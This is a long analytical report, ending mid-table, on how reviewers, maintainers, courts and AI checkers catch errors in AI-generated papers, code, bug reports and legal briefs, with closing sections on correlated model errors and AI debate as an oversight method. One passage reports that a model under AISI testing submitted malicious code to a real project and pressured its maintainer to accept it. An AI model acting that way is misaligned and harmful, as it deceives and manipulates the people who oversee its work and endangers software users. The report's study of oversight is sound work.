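Experts can find more when they know what to look for. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-generated research proposals and papers specifically for plagiarism. The experts judged that 24% either paraphrased the method of an existing work or borrowed heavily from one. Ordinary reviewers also consider whether an idea is new, but they rarely start by assuming that someone has copied it.

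Reviewers seem to reject much AI-generated work for other reasons. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, found several hundred submissions to ICLR 2026 that appeared to be entirely AI-written. Submissions with more AI text had lower average scores. Detectors make mistakes, and authors may use AI to write up research they did themselves, so this is only indirect evidence about AI-generated research. About a fifth of the reviews also appeared to be AI-written, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025).

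The scores that Esau and colleagues list for ICLR submissions with fabricated references follow a similar pattern. Only four of the 50 papers averaged 6 or more, although two of those averaged 8. Most would probably have been rejected even if nobody had noticed the fabrications. Reviewers may therefore keep out more bad papers than their detection rate for any particular error suggests. An error is most likely to be published when the paper is otherwise impressive.

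### More submissions and harsher penalties

NeurIPS received 12,343 valid submissions to its main track in 2023 and 21,575 in 2025, a 75% increase. Conferences have had to recruit many more reviewers. Sakai and colleagues say this has lowered the standard for who can review, and that reviewers often have to assess papers on unfamiliar topics. Such reviewers are less likely to notice that a supposedly well-known paper does not exist.

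Organisers have responded by checking references themselves and punishing authors for fabrications. ICLR let authors appeal against a rejection for fabricated references, and it also rejects papers that make extensive use of AI without disclosing it. ACL went further in 2026 and rejected accepted papers that had failed its final search, even though some authors might have booked their travel. Correcting the references does not reinstate those papers, which must go through the normal resubmission process. NeurIPS can also revoke an acceptance, and arXiv can bar authors from submitting for a year, according to Tay.

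Sakai and colleagues think immediate penalties are unfair because some authors may have copied a fabricated reference without using AI. They found a nonexistent ACL paper listed in Google Scholar, and Xu and colleagues found the same invalid reference in 16 papers. Sakai and colleagues would rather give authors a tool to check their references before submission and ask them to correct mistakes found later. Copying a reference without opening the paper is still careless, but researchers did it long before chatbots existed.

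In the inspection game, a larger penalty does little unless someone is likely to check. Software has made checking much cheaper. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one large scan at about four cents per paper, so scanning all the submissions to ICLR 2026 would cost less than $800. Most of what remains is the time people spend. When Stringhini and Blackburn tested their program on the 50 NeurIPS papers, it raised 172 alarms, 107 of them real, and the two researchers sorted through them all in minutes.

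Authors can run the same software before they submit. Stringhini and Blackburn accept that this will help people hide their use of AI, but would still prefer the false references to disappear. Reviewers would then lose one of the easiest signs of careless AI use. They would still have to find real references that do not support the claims attached to them, which Stringhini and Blackburn consider more insidious.

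## Code review: what maintainers do with AI-written changes and bug reports

When a contributor to a software project opens a pull request, the project's servers usually build the program with the proposed change and run its automated tests. A maintainer then reads the change, comments on particular lines and may ask for revisions. The contributor uploads a new version, the tests run again, and this continues until the maintainer merges the change or closes the pull request without merging it.

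Maintainers have little time to read each change, but they may have to repair a bad one years after accepting it. A coding agent, an AI system that can carry out a programming task from start to finish, may write a change in minutes, but the maintainer still has to work out what it does. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites research at Microsoft that found, long before coding agents existed, that understanding the change was reviewers' main difficulty.

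Maintainers can also become targets because they have the power to approve changes. In July 2026, during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and pressured its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and SecurityWeek reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

### How often maintainers accept agents' changes

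Most research on this question uses AIDev, a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan released in 2025. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), it contains 932,791 pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Researchers usually study a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. OpenAI's Codex opened 65% of these, so averages across the subset mostly describe Codex.

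Maintainers seem to accept agents' changes somewhat less often than people's. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) compared pull requests that developers made using Anthropic's Claude Code with human-written ones from the same developers and projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of the agent's changes and 91.0% of the human ones. They took about as long over both, and merged most of each without revision.

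Acceptance rates depend heavily on which pull requests researchers count. For GitHub's Copilot agent, *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives a rate of 45%. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), also using data from AIDev, gives 68%, but it includes only closed pull requests from projects with permissive licences, and only those on which someone other than the creator had commented. The ranking of agents changes too. Codex comes first in *A Task-Level Evaluation*, at 83%, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) puts Claude first.

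Acceptance also depends on the type of task. Maintainers accepted 92% of Codex's documentation changes, where a mistake is unlikely to break anything. They rejected bug fixes much more often. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected 1,497 of 3,225 fixes by four other agents, or 46%.

Studies also disagree about how closely people look at AI-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that maintainers merged agents' pull requests several times faster than human ones and discussed them less. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged changes had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen almost to the human rate of about 14%, which suggests that maintainers had become more careful. But another 2026 study followed individual reviewers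 and found that they approved more and commented less over time.

Part of the difficulty is deciding who counts as a reviewer. A developer often gives an agent a task and then reads the result. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work.

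### What a rejection or a merge means

An acceptance rate would measure error detection only if maintainers decided whether to merge changes based on their correctness. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, tested whether they do by reading the comments, test results and later edits on 717 pull requests from AIDev. Two people independently classified each pull request.

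| Reason for rejection | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change clearly failed, for example by breaking tests | 126 | 35.7% |
| Workflow, such as a duplicate or an abandoned request | 110 | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 117 | 33.1% |

Only about a third of the rejections were therefore clearly detected errors. Some in the last group may also have been errors, since a maintainer who spots a bad change can close it without explaining why. Clear failures made up 48% of Codex's rejections but only 24% of those for Devin, Cognition's agent. Far more of Devin's rejections were due to workflow problems.

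Merges are also hard to interpret. Of the 364 merged changes in the sample, 79% showed no sign that anyone had asked for a revision or made one. A maintainer may have read such a change carefully and found nothing wrong, or may have glanced at it and trusted the tests. In 15% of merges, reviewers had asked the agent to revise its work or fixed the code themselves. These corrections commonly concerned missing tests, test configuration or the project's conventions rather than whether the main function worked.

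A merge can also reflect trust in the contributor. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) notes that even before coding agents existed, researchers had linked acceptance to the contributor's standing. It also cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that a merge was a weak indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

### Errors that surface after a merge

Later repairs can reveal errors that maintainers missed. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) searched for fixes merged within 30 days of an agent's change that edited at least one of the same files. Many of these fixes were unrelated to the original change. Two of the researchers therefore classified a sample of 50 by hand, and the team used a language model to classify the remaining 4,700 or so. One of the two rechecked some of the model's answers and found that 90% of the fixes it had identified there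 were genuine.

Of 4,505 merged changes by agents, 4.5% needed a genuine fix within 30 days. In a shorter period that covered both agents and people, 3.7% of agents' changes and 2.3% of human changes needed a fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.39, so the true difference could be small or more than twofold. Half of the fixes arrived in the first week.

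A fix shows only that somebody noticed a problem. A bug that appears on rare inputs may take years to surface, and the study doesn't measure how serious the bugs were. The comparison may also overstate the difference between agents and people. About 70% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the same agent, and if an agent makes repairs easy, its users may fix small faults that other developers would leave alone. The changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they are weak evidence about newer agents.

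Both this study and the one by Peralta and colleagues draw on AIDev, so their results can be combined into a rough detection rate. Peralta's team started with 3,620 rejected changes and 6,179 merged ones. If 35.7% of the rejected changes were clear failures, the process stopped about 1,290 bad changes. If 4.5% of the merged ones needed a fix, about 280 got through:

1,290 / (1,290 + 280) = 82%

This detection rate is almost certainly too high, because it leaves out errors that weren't fixed within a month. If there were four of these for each error fixed in that time, about 1,400 bad changes would have got through, and the detection rate would be 48%. Automated tests found some of the 1,290, so the rate for human reviewers alone would be even lower.

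### Maintainers judge patches that passed the tests

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an experiment comparing maintainers' judgements of AI-written fixes with the results of automated tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI system attempts to fix each problem and succeeds if its fix passes a set of tests.

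It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the oldest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the newest. For each patch, the maintainers said whether they would merge it and, if not, gave their main reason.

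The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another or change their standards over time. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest acceptance rate a model could reasonably reach, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches had functional errors the tests had missed: they did not properly solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The acceptance rate hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but more of the failures were due to code quality and fewer to failed tests.

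The models could not revise their work after a comment, which made the experiment harder for them than ordinary code review. METR made it easier by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, even though many projects would insist on tests. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

The maintainers also rejected 15 of the 47 human patches, although their own projects had accepted all of them. On average they thought the human patches were about 90% of the way to being ready, so many of these rejections were probably about details. If researchers counted every objection as a detected error, they would include many that other competent maintainers do not consider errors.

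### What human reviewers notice in code

In human-written code, most of the defects that reviewers find make the code harder to understand or change, rather than making it behave wrongly. Farrag summarises a 2009 study that found this in reviews at companies and in student courses. A 2014 study of two open-source projects found the same pattern in the changes that followed a review. On agents' pull requests, however, a 2026 study found that functional correctness was the most common subject of comments. Agents may make more functional errors than people do, but the study didn't compare the two, and it used a language model to sort the comments.

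Reviewers can spot some errors only if they know the rest of the project. In one of Farrag's examples, an agent edited the Phoenix project's documentation, and a reviewer pointed out that it should feature a different function, which already existed in a file the agent had not touched. Farrag checked 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named something outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the software he used misses many such references. The odds that a comment named something outside the change were 35% higher in a project with ten times as many code files. Reviewers of human changes did much the same.

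Reviewers' knowledge of the code is hard to replace. Farrag cites earlier work that found more defects after release in parts of a program where more of the reviewers lacked experience with that part. Inexperience may not be the cause, since the most complicated parts of a program may have both more defects and more outside reviewers. Reviewers' comments are also less useful on changes that touch more files.

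Heavy use of AI could erode reviewers' knowledge of the program. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues developed a theory from 3,100 blog posts and online discussions by programmers. They propose that large amounts of AI-written code make reviewers read less carefully, so reviewers understand less of the program and their later reviews get worse. The researchers present this as a hypothesis for others to test, and many of the programmers whose posts they studied have strong opinions or products to sell.

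None of these studies gives a detection rate, because they record what reviewers said and not what they overlooked. The *BMJ* experiments could measure one because the researchers had planted the errors themselves. For code, researchers could take changes that turned out to contain bugs, give them to maintainers who had not seen them, and count how many of the bugs the maintainers found.

Software has something close to an audit, because people now use AI to search old code for bugs that reviewers missed. One of the best-documented examples is curl, a free data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations on phones, cars, televisions and servers. By May 2026 the project had published 188 security vulnerabilities in nearly thirty years. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that by November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities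 in 2026 alone. Most of the recent ones were minor, but they were in code that many people had already read and tested. These figures don't show what share of bugs reviewers catch, because nobody counted the bugs that curl's reviewers had stopped.

### The curl bug bounty

People submitted false AI-generated bug reports to curl before AI tools became good at finding real flaws in it. During 2025, the project's bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting security vulnerabilities, received more and more reports in which an AI had described a convincing but nonexistent problem. Maintainers had to study each one, because ignoring a real vulnerability could put a huge number of users at risk.

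Stenberg tried several ways to stop the false reports, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public helped somewhat, but not enough.

In January 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours, bringing its total for the year to 20, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Stenberg ended the bug bounty payments at the end of that month. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project as saying that the prospect of payment had tempted people to invent flaws "in bad faith".

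A hypothetical example shows why this happened. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 and a careless report has a 2% chance of earning it, so each report is worth an average of $20 to its sender. Hardly anyone would spend a day writing one for that, but if an AI can write it in a minute, sending hundreds makes sense. Maintainers would receive 49 false reports for every real one. If each false report took two hours to disprove, they would spend 98 hours on false reports for each real vulnerability.

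The project could discourage these reports by asking for a deposit and returning it only if the report was valid. With a $25 deposit, the careless reporter would lose $24.50 on average to gain $20, and would stop. A careful researcher whose reports were right half the time would lose $12.50 on average to gain $500. But a deposit might also deter beginners, who sometimes find real bugs, and people who can't easily send money abroad.

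Opposing lawyers are also rewarded for finding fault, but a lawyer who accuses the other side of inventing a case has to sign the accusation and can be sanctioned for fabricating it. The judge can also check the accusation in minutes. The people who sent false reports to curl were often anonymous, lost nothing when they were wrong, and made claims that took an expert hours to disprove.

### After the payments stopped

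For a month after the bounty ended, curl took security reports on GitHub. In March 2026 it returned to the HackerOne platform, but without paying for reports. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that false AI reports were no longer a problem. Nearly every report still showed signs of AI, but most were now very good. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, 15–16% of reports proved to be real vulnerabilities.

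Ending the payments may have driven away the worst reporters, but it probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. When asked online what had changed, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Developers of many other projects, including Linux, Firefox and Python, told him they had seen the same trend, and those projects presumably had not all changed their rewards in the same month.

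Maintainers' work did not shrink as the reports improved. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate, or more than one a day. The team had to verify each claim and judge how serious it was. If it was real, they also had to write a fix, find out which versions were affected and publish a warning. Stenberg was working about 50 hours a week before the increase, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

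In July, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and had time to review queued pull requests. Checking vulnerability reports had been taking time away from reviewing code, so even accurate reports can weaken a project's ordinary review.

AI tools were also finding serious flaws. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's new scanner to find a bug that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The project rated the bug high severity, making it only the third vulnerability with that rating since 2021. According to Stenberg, the team brought its next release forward to fix this and 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

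Most of what AI scanners report to curl is much less important. In May, Anthropic's model Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the maintainers accepted one. It also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with very few false alarms. In June, a security engineer at Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, listed 22 issues. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 12 June that the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

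The largest batch came on 5 November, when Anthropic's scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities at once. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg explains how the maintainers classified them:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Only 11% of the findings the scanner reported as vulnerabilities were vulnerabilities, but 91% identified something worth fixing. Only one report was completely wrong, and a maintainer who made the change it recommended would have given curl the very vulnerability the report warned about.

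The maintainers have also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the first figure. Many of the bugs AI finds depend on combinations of settings that no real user is likely to choose. Since late October, people have had to submit all but the most serious reports in public, so that volunteers outside the team can help assess them. Public reporting gives attackers a little longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix, a risk the project accepts only for less serious flaws.

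Some of the scanner's reports came with almost exactly the right fix, but more often the maintainers had to read a very long report and write the fix themselves. They had not yet dealt with eleven of the bugs when Stenberg described the batch. He wrote that if the findings stayed so trivial, the project might reconsider taking part.

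## When the checking party also uses AI

AI makes checking cheaper, but it can lead the producer and the checking party to miss the same errors. In the inspection game, the saving can outweigh a loss of accuracy. Suppose an AI tool cuts the cost of a check from $600 to $60 but finds only 45% of errors instead of 90%. With the other starting numbers unchanged, the equilibrium error rate falls from 11.1% to 2.2%.

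That calculation treats every error as equally easy to find. If the AI that writes a brief and the AI that checks it tend to get the same points wrong, some errors will get past every check, however little time or money it takes. Filers also have little reason to remove errors that no opponent is likely to find.

AI also gives checkers more work. Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of free ChatGPT models, up to late 2025, to draft the same 92 legal documents. False citations fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. The later models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify.

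### AI that checks legal citations

Liu and colleagues at Princeton built a benchmark of 1,300 short passages. It includes the excerpts from appeal briefs described earlier and 300 statements by language models about what courts decided in real cases, most of them wrong. The researchers tested the checkers on 390 of the passages.

In one test, a GPT-5 agent listed every citation, quotation and legal claim in a passage and marked each one as correct, false or undecided. It could search CourtListener (a free database of American decisions), search the web, or open a decision and look for the quoted words. It updated the list after each step and had at most 30 steps per passage. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors with these tools and 58.2% without them.

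| Planted error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case that does not exist | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Name and citation from different cases | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Wrong page reference | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented case | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |

The perfect scores for nonexistent cases probably overstate how well such cases would be caught in practice. The researchers invented those citations using series of law reports that do not exist, whereas a chatbot may invent a case in a real series. Misrepresentations of real cases are harder to catch and also common. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports that Charlotin's database had reached 2,203 matters by 19 October 2026. In 933 of them, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support.

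Liu and colleagues also looked at why GPT-5 missed errors. In 37% of the misses they examined, the agent ran out of steps before verifying the citation. In another 31%, it stopped early, overlooked part of the passage or gave its answer in the wrong format. More steps would probably help but would cost more, and the agent wasted many of the steps it had on repeated searches.

### What an F1 score of 55% means

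Researchers often combine precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is low if either number is low, so a checker can't do well simply by flagging everything. GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0%. Rearranging the formula gives the precision:

P = (F1 × R) / (2R − F1) = (0.550 × 0.844) / (1.688 − 0.550) = 0.408

This matches the precision that Liu and colleagues report.

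Many false alarms came from gaps in the free database. The test passages contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them as false, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can dismiss such an alarm quickly, but a self-represented litigant may not be able to.

About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contain an error. In 1,000 citations like these, GPT-5 would find 208 of the 246 errors and raise about 301 false alarms, or 40 for every 100 correct citations. Claude Code would raise about six per 100. If those rates stayed the same in filings with fewer errors, precision would fall steeply:

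| Citations with an error | GPT-5 precision | Claude Code precision |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6% (the benchmark) | 41% | 76% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% |

For a brief with 50 citations, one of them false, GPT-5 would raise about 20 false alarms and Claude Code about three. These figures are rough because a checker can flag several parts of one citation. A busy opponent might prefer Claude Code even though it is more likely to miss the error.

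Demir tested newer models on a related task in October 2026. Each question shows a passage in which a court cites a case, with the court's description of that case removed. The model has to pick the right description from five options or answer that none of them is right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right description with one from another case. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong description in 38% of these questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in 67% and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81%. These are small, cheap models running with little reasoning, so the strongest current models may do much better.

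Demir also tested decision models, a new kind of AI that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong description in 30% of the altered questions. But it also rejected the right description in 26% of the unaltered ones, while the ordinary language models each did so in 8% or less.

Courts could run such tools themselves. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, suggest screening documents at or before filing. This would be most useful in default judgments and other proceedings without an active opponent, although clerks would have to handle false alarms.

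### AI reviewers of scientific papers

Many peer reviewers already use AI. A fifth of ICLR's 2026 reviews, or roughly 15,000, appeared to be AI-written. If these were spread at random, about 18% of papers with four reviews would have at least two of them. Some of these reviewers may only have asked AI to polish their own comments.

When a reviewer delegates the work to AI, how much the editor loses depends on how well AI reviews papers. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a slightly wrong number to a conclusion that contradicted the abstract. They gave the papers to twelve AI systems, including their own, Skepthical, which runs code to check calculations and reads the sources a paper cites. The table compares Skepthical with GPT-5.5, which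 was given a long set of instructions.

| Planted error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdescribed source | 18% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
| Wrong number | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Wrong mathematics | 76% | 74% | 91% | 78% |
| Other, such as a contradiction | 73% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| All errors | 61% | 71% | 81% | 77% |

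Results depended heavily on the model and the instructions. When the researchers used a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. The 978-line instructions raised Gemini's score to 37%. A reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot with a short request may therefore get a very poor check. A small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews found fewer than 2% of the errors in either field.

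Zubeldia and colleagues also gave each system clean copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These figures aren't comparable with the precision of the legal checkers, because the researchers did not count ambiguous objections as false. Language models also did most of the scoring, and a person checked the detection results for only one paper.

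AI reviewers have particular trouble noticing what is missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting important sentences. GPT-5.5 found 71 of them, and a commercial service called Reviewer3 found 30. The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. In one paper, for instance, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors reported every measure they took. Without that statement, a careful reviewer would ask whether they had left out results they did not like.

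GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 per paper. Refine.ink, another commercial service, cost about $50 and found 57 errors. Litvak did not measure false alarms. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers and found 66 planted errors, so someone would have had to read about 70 comments per paper to find out which were right.

Tests with planted errors can be repeated on many subjects. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) also reports how well AI finds different types of error. The Reviewer3 system found 35% of the planted errors in experiments but only 10% of those in reasoning. However, Reviewer3 and another system in the test make only five to ten comments per paper, so they may detect errors that they don't report.

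Real reviews can be used to test AI on naturally occurring errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses human reviewers' comments on 78 papers, from which experts picked out those that were correct, important and well supported. Claude Opus 4.5 raised 38% of these points, and 75% of its own comments met the same standard. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 27% and 94%. An AI reviewer can also find genuine faults that every human missed, which the 38% and 27% figures don't count.

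Human reviewers in the *BMJ* experiment found 29% of the major errors, less than half the share that GPT-5.5 found in either study with planted errors. But the papers and errors were different, so the comparison is weak evidence of who would do better on the same manuscript. An editor could reasonably use AI to check numbers and equations and ask people to consider what the authors left out.

### AI reviewers of code

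In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. The model learned from examples in which contractors inserted bugs into the code and described them as a reviewer would. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's criticism to that of human contractors 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found more bugs than the contractors but reported some that did not exist. Contractors working with it found about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports.

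AI tools can raise few false alarms when they examine mature software. About nine in ten of the Anthropic scanner's reports on curl identified something worth fixing. Nobody knows what share of curl's bugs the scanner missed. Curl is unusually well tested and has expert maintainers, so these results are a poor guide to how AI reviewers perform on everyday pull requests.

### Withers v. City of Aberdeen: false citations on both sides

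A party that uses AI carelessly may be a poor check on an opponent who does the same. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over legal fees. In November 2025 the city's lawyers filed a brief asking the court to decide the case without a trial. The brief cited a nonexistent decision, and Withers's lawyers replied with a brief that cited two more. The city's lawyers also cited three nonexistent decisions in a separate motion.

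Judge Sharion Aycock could not find cases cited in each side's filings. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), she told the lawyers to bring two copies of each case to a hearing. All four lawyers first learned from this order that their own filings cited invented cases, so neither side had pointed out the other's.

The *Sanctions Order* issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi on 8 June 2026 explains how this happened. The city's lead lawyer, Kathryn Williams, had used research software built for the states where her firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi. Withers's lead lawyer, Kathleen Wilson, had drafted her brief with a program called First Drafts. Neither lawyer checked the results. Each lawyer's filings also carried the signature of a local colleague who had not reviewed them.

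Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case. She fined Williams $3,500, Wilson $2,500 and the two local lawyers $1,000 each, and barred Williams and Wilson from appearing in her district for two years. She had already cancelled the March trial, and the clients now had 60 days to find new lawyers. Wilson had apologised at the hearing in January, but in March she filed two more documents in a bankruptcy court, both citing authorities invented by AI.

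The check failed because nobody ran a simple search, which would have exposed all six invented cases. The two sides used different tools and cited different invented cases, so the failure was not due to a shared blind spot in the AI. Lawyers who do not verify their own citations are probably less likely to verify an opponent's, and those who suspect a problem in their own brief have reason not to raise the subject. The inspection game leaves this out because it treats verifying one's own work and checking the other side's as separate decisions.

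### How often language models make the same mistakes

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If they miss them independently, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same errors, both miss 20%, and the second checker adds nothing. Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation between their misses, r, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they coincide:

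share that both miss = 0.04 + 0.16r

If each party misses 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 12% of errors, three times the 4% expected if their misses were independent. When both parties have the same miss rate m and their misses have correlation r, the share of errors both miss is m² + r × m(1 − m).

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random wrong choices would have matched 33% of the time. Errors matched more often between models from the same company, and also between the more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

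Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the other models. The grader accepted any wrong answer it had also given, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models. An AI reviewer could pass a false claim in an AI-written paper for the same reason.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. If two checkers each missed 20% of mistakes and their misses were correlated at 0.77, both would miss the same mistake about 16% of the time. But forecasting is a different task from checking, and these models are old.

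Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers, and the repeat runs found no additional errors. So if an author corrected everything GPT-5.5 found, a reviewer using the same model would find almost nothing, even though 29 errors remained. Other systems could find 22 of those 29.

Different AI systems still tend to miss the same errors. If the eleven systems Litvak lists had missed errors independently, the chance that all of them would miss a given error would have been about one in 6,500, but they all missed seven out of 100. Several of the systems were versions of the same model, but the deleted sentences were also hard for any of them to notice.

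Agreement between two models is useful but incomplete evidence that an answer is right. Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a decision model from Perplexity chose the same one. This cut the share of questions with a wrong citation from 18.4% to 9.4%. The Perplexity model gave a wrong citation on about 26% of all the questions, so if the two models had erred independently, both would have been wrong on at most about 5% of the questions, which is less than the observed 9.4%. The check also raised the share of questions sent to a person even though the right answer was available, from 3.0% to 12.7%.

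How people combine the models matters too. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly. A majority vote got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. A vote overrules a lone model that is right, whereas in an adversarial check a single objection can be enough if the judge can confirm it, for example by looking up a case. But the judge then has to deal with every model's false alarms.

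Requiring a checker to read the original source can also make it rely less on what its models learned in training. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, Claude Code could download a manuscript's cited papers but never did so in astrophysics, where it found 27% of the misdescribed sources. Skepthical, which had to read the cited papers, found 47%, but it also combined models from three companies, which may explain part of the difference. In machine learning, Claude Code found 60% and Skepthical 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. The models had probably learned enough of that field's literature in training to recognise many of the errors without reading the cited papers.

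## Debate between AI systems: the proposal and its proofs

In debate, the designers fix the rules in advance and use the outcome to train the AI systems, whereas lawyers, reviewers and maintainers who use AI to check AI-generated work decide for themselves how to do so. In the version that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two systems take turns making short statements to defend their answers to a question. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

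The game is zero-sum, so neither system gains by helping the other. The two can be copies of one model that learns by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go. Another model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts, so people need to judge only some of the debates. After training, the debating model can answer questions without a debate.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. Neither lists every attraction of the two places. If Alice then switched to Hawaii, she would lose because she had stopped defending Alaska. A debate therefore follows a single line of argument, and the judge only has to rule on its final step.

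The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues leave the assumption to be tested by experiment, because it may hold in some settings but not in others.

### Finding one error in 1,024 numbers

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has no time to add them up. Alice says 51,300, but the true total is 51,200. The rules require her to give a total for each half of the list. Her two subtotals have to add up to 51,300, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice splits it in two and gives a total for each part, and they continue until the disputed part is short enough for the judge to check.

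| Choices Bob has made | Numbers in dispute | True total | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 51,200 | 51,300 |
| 1 | 512 | 25,900 | 26,000 |
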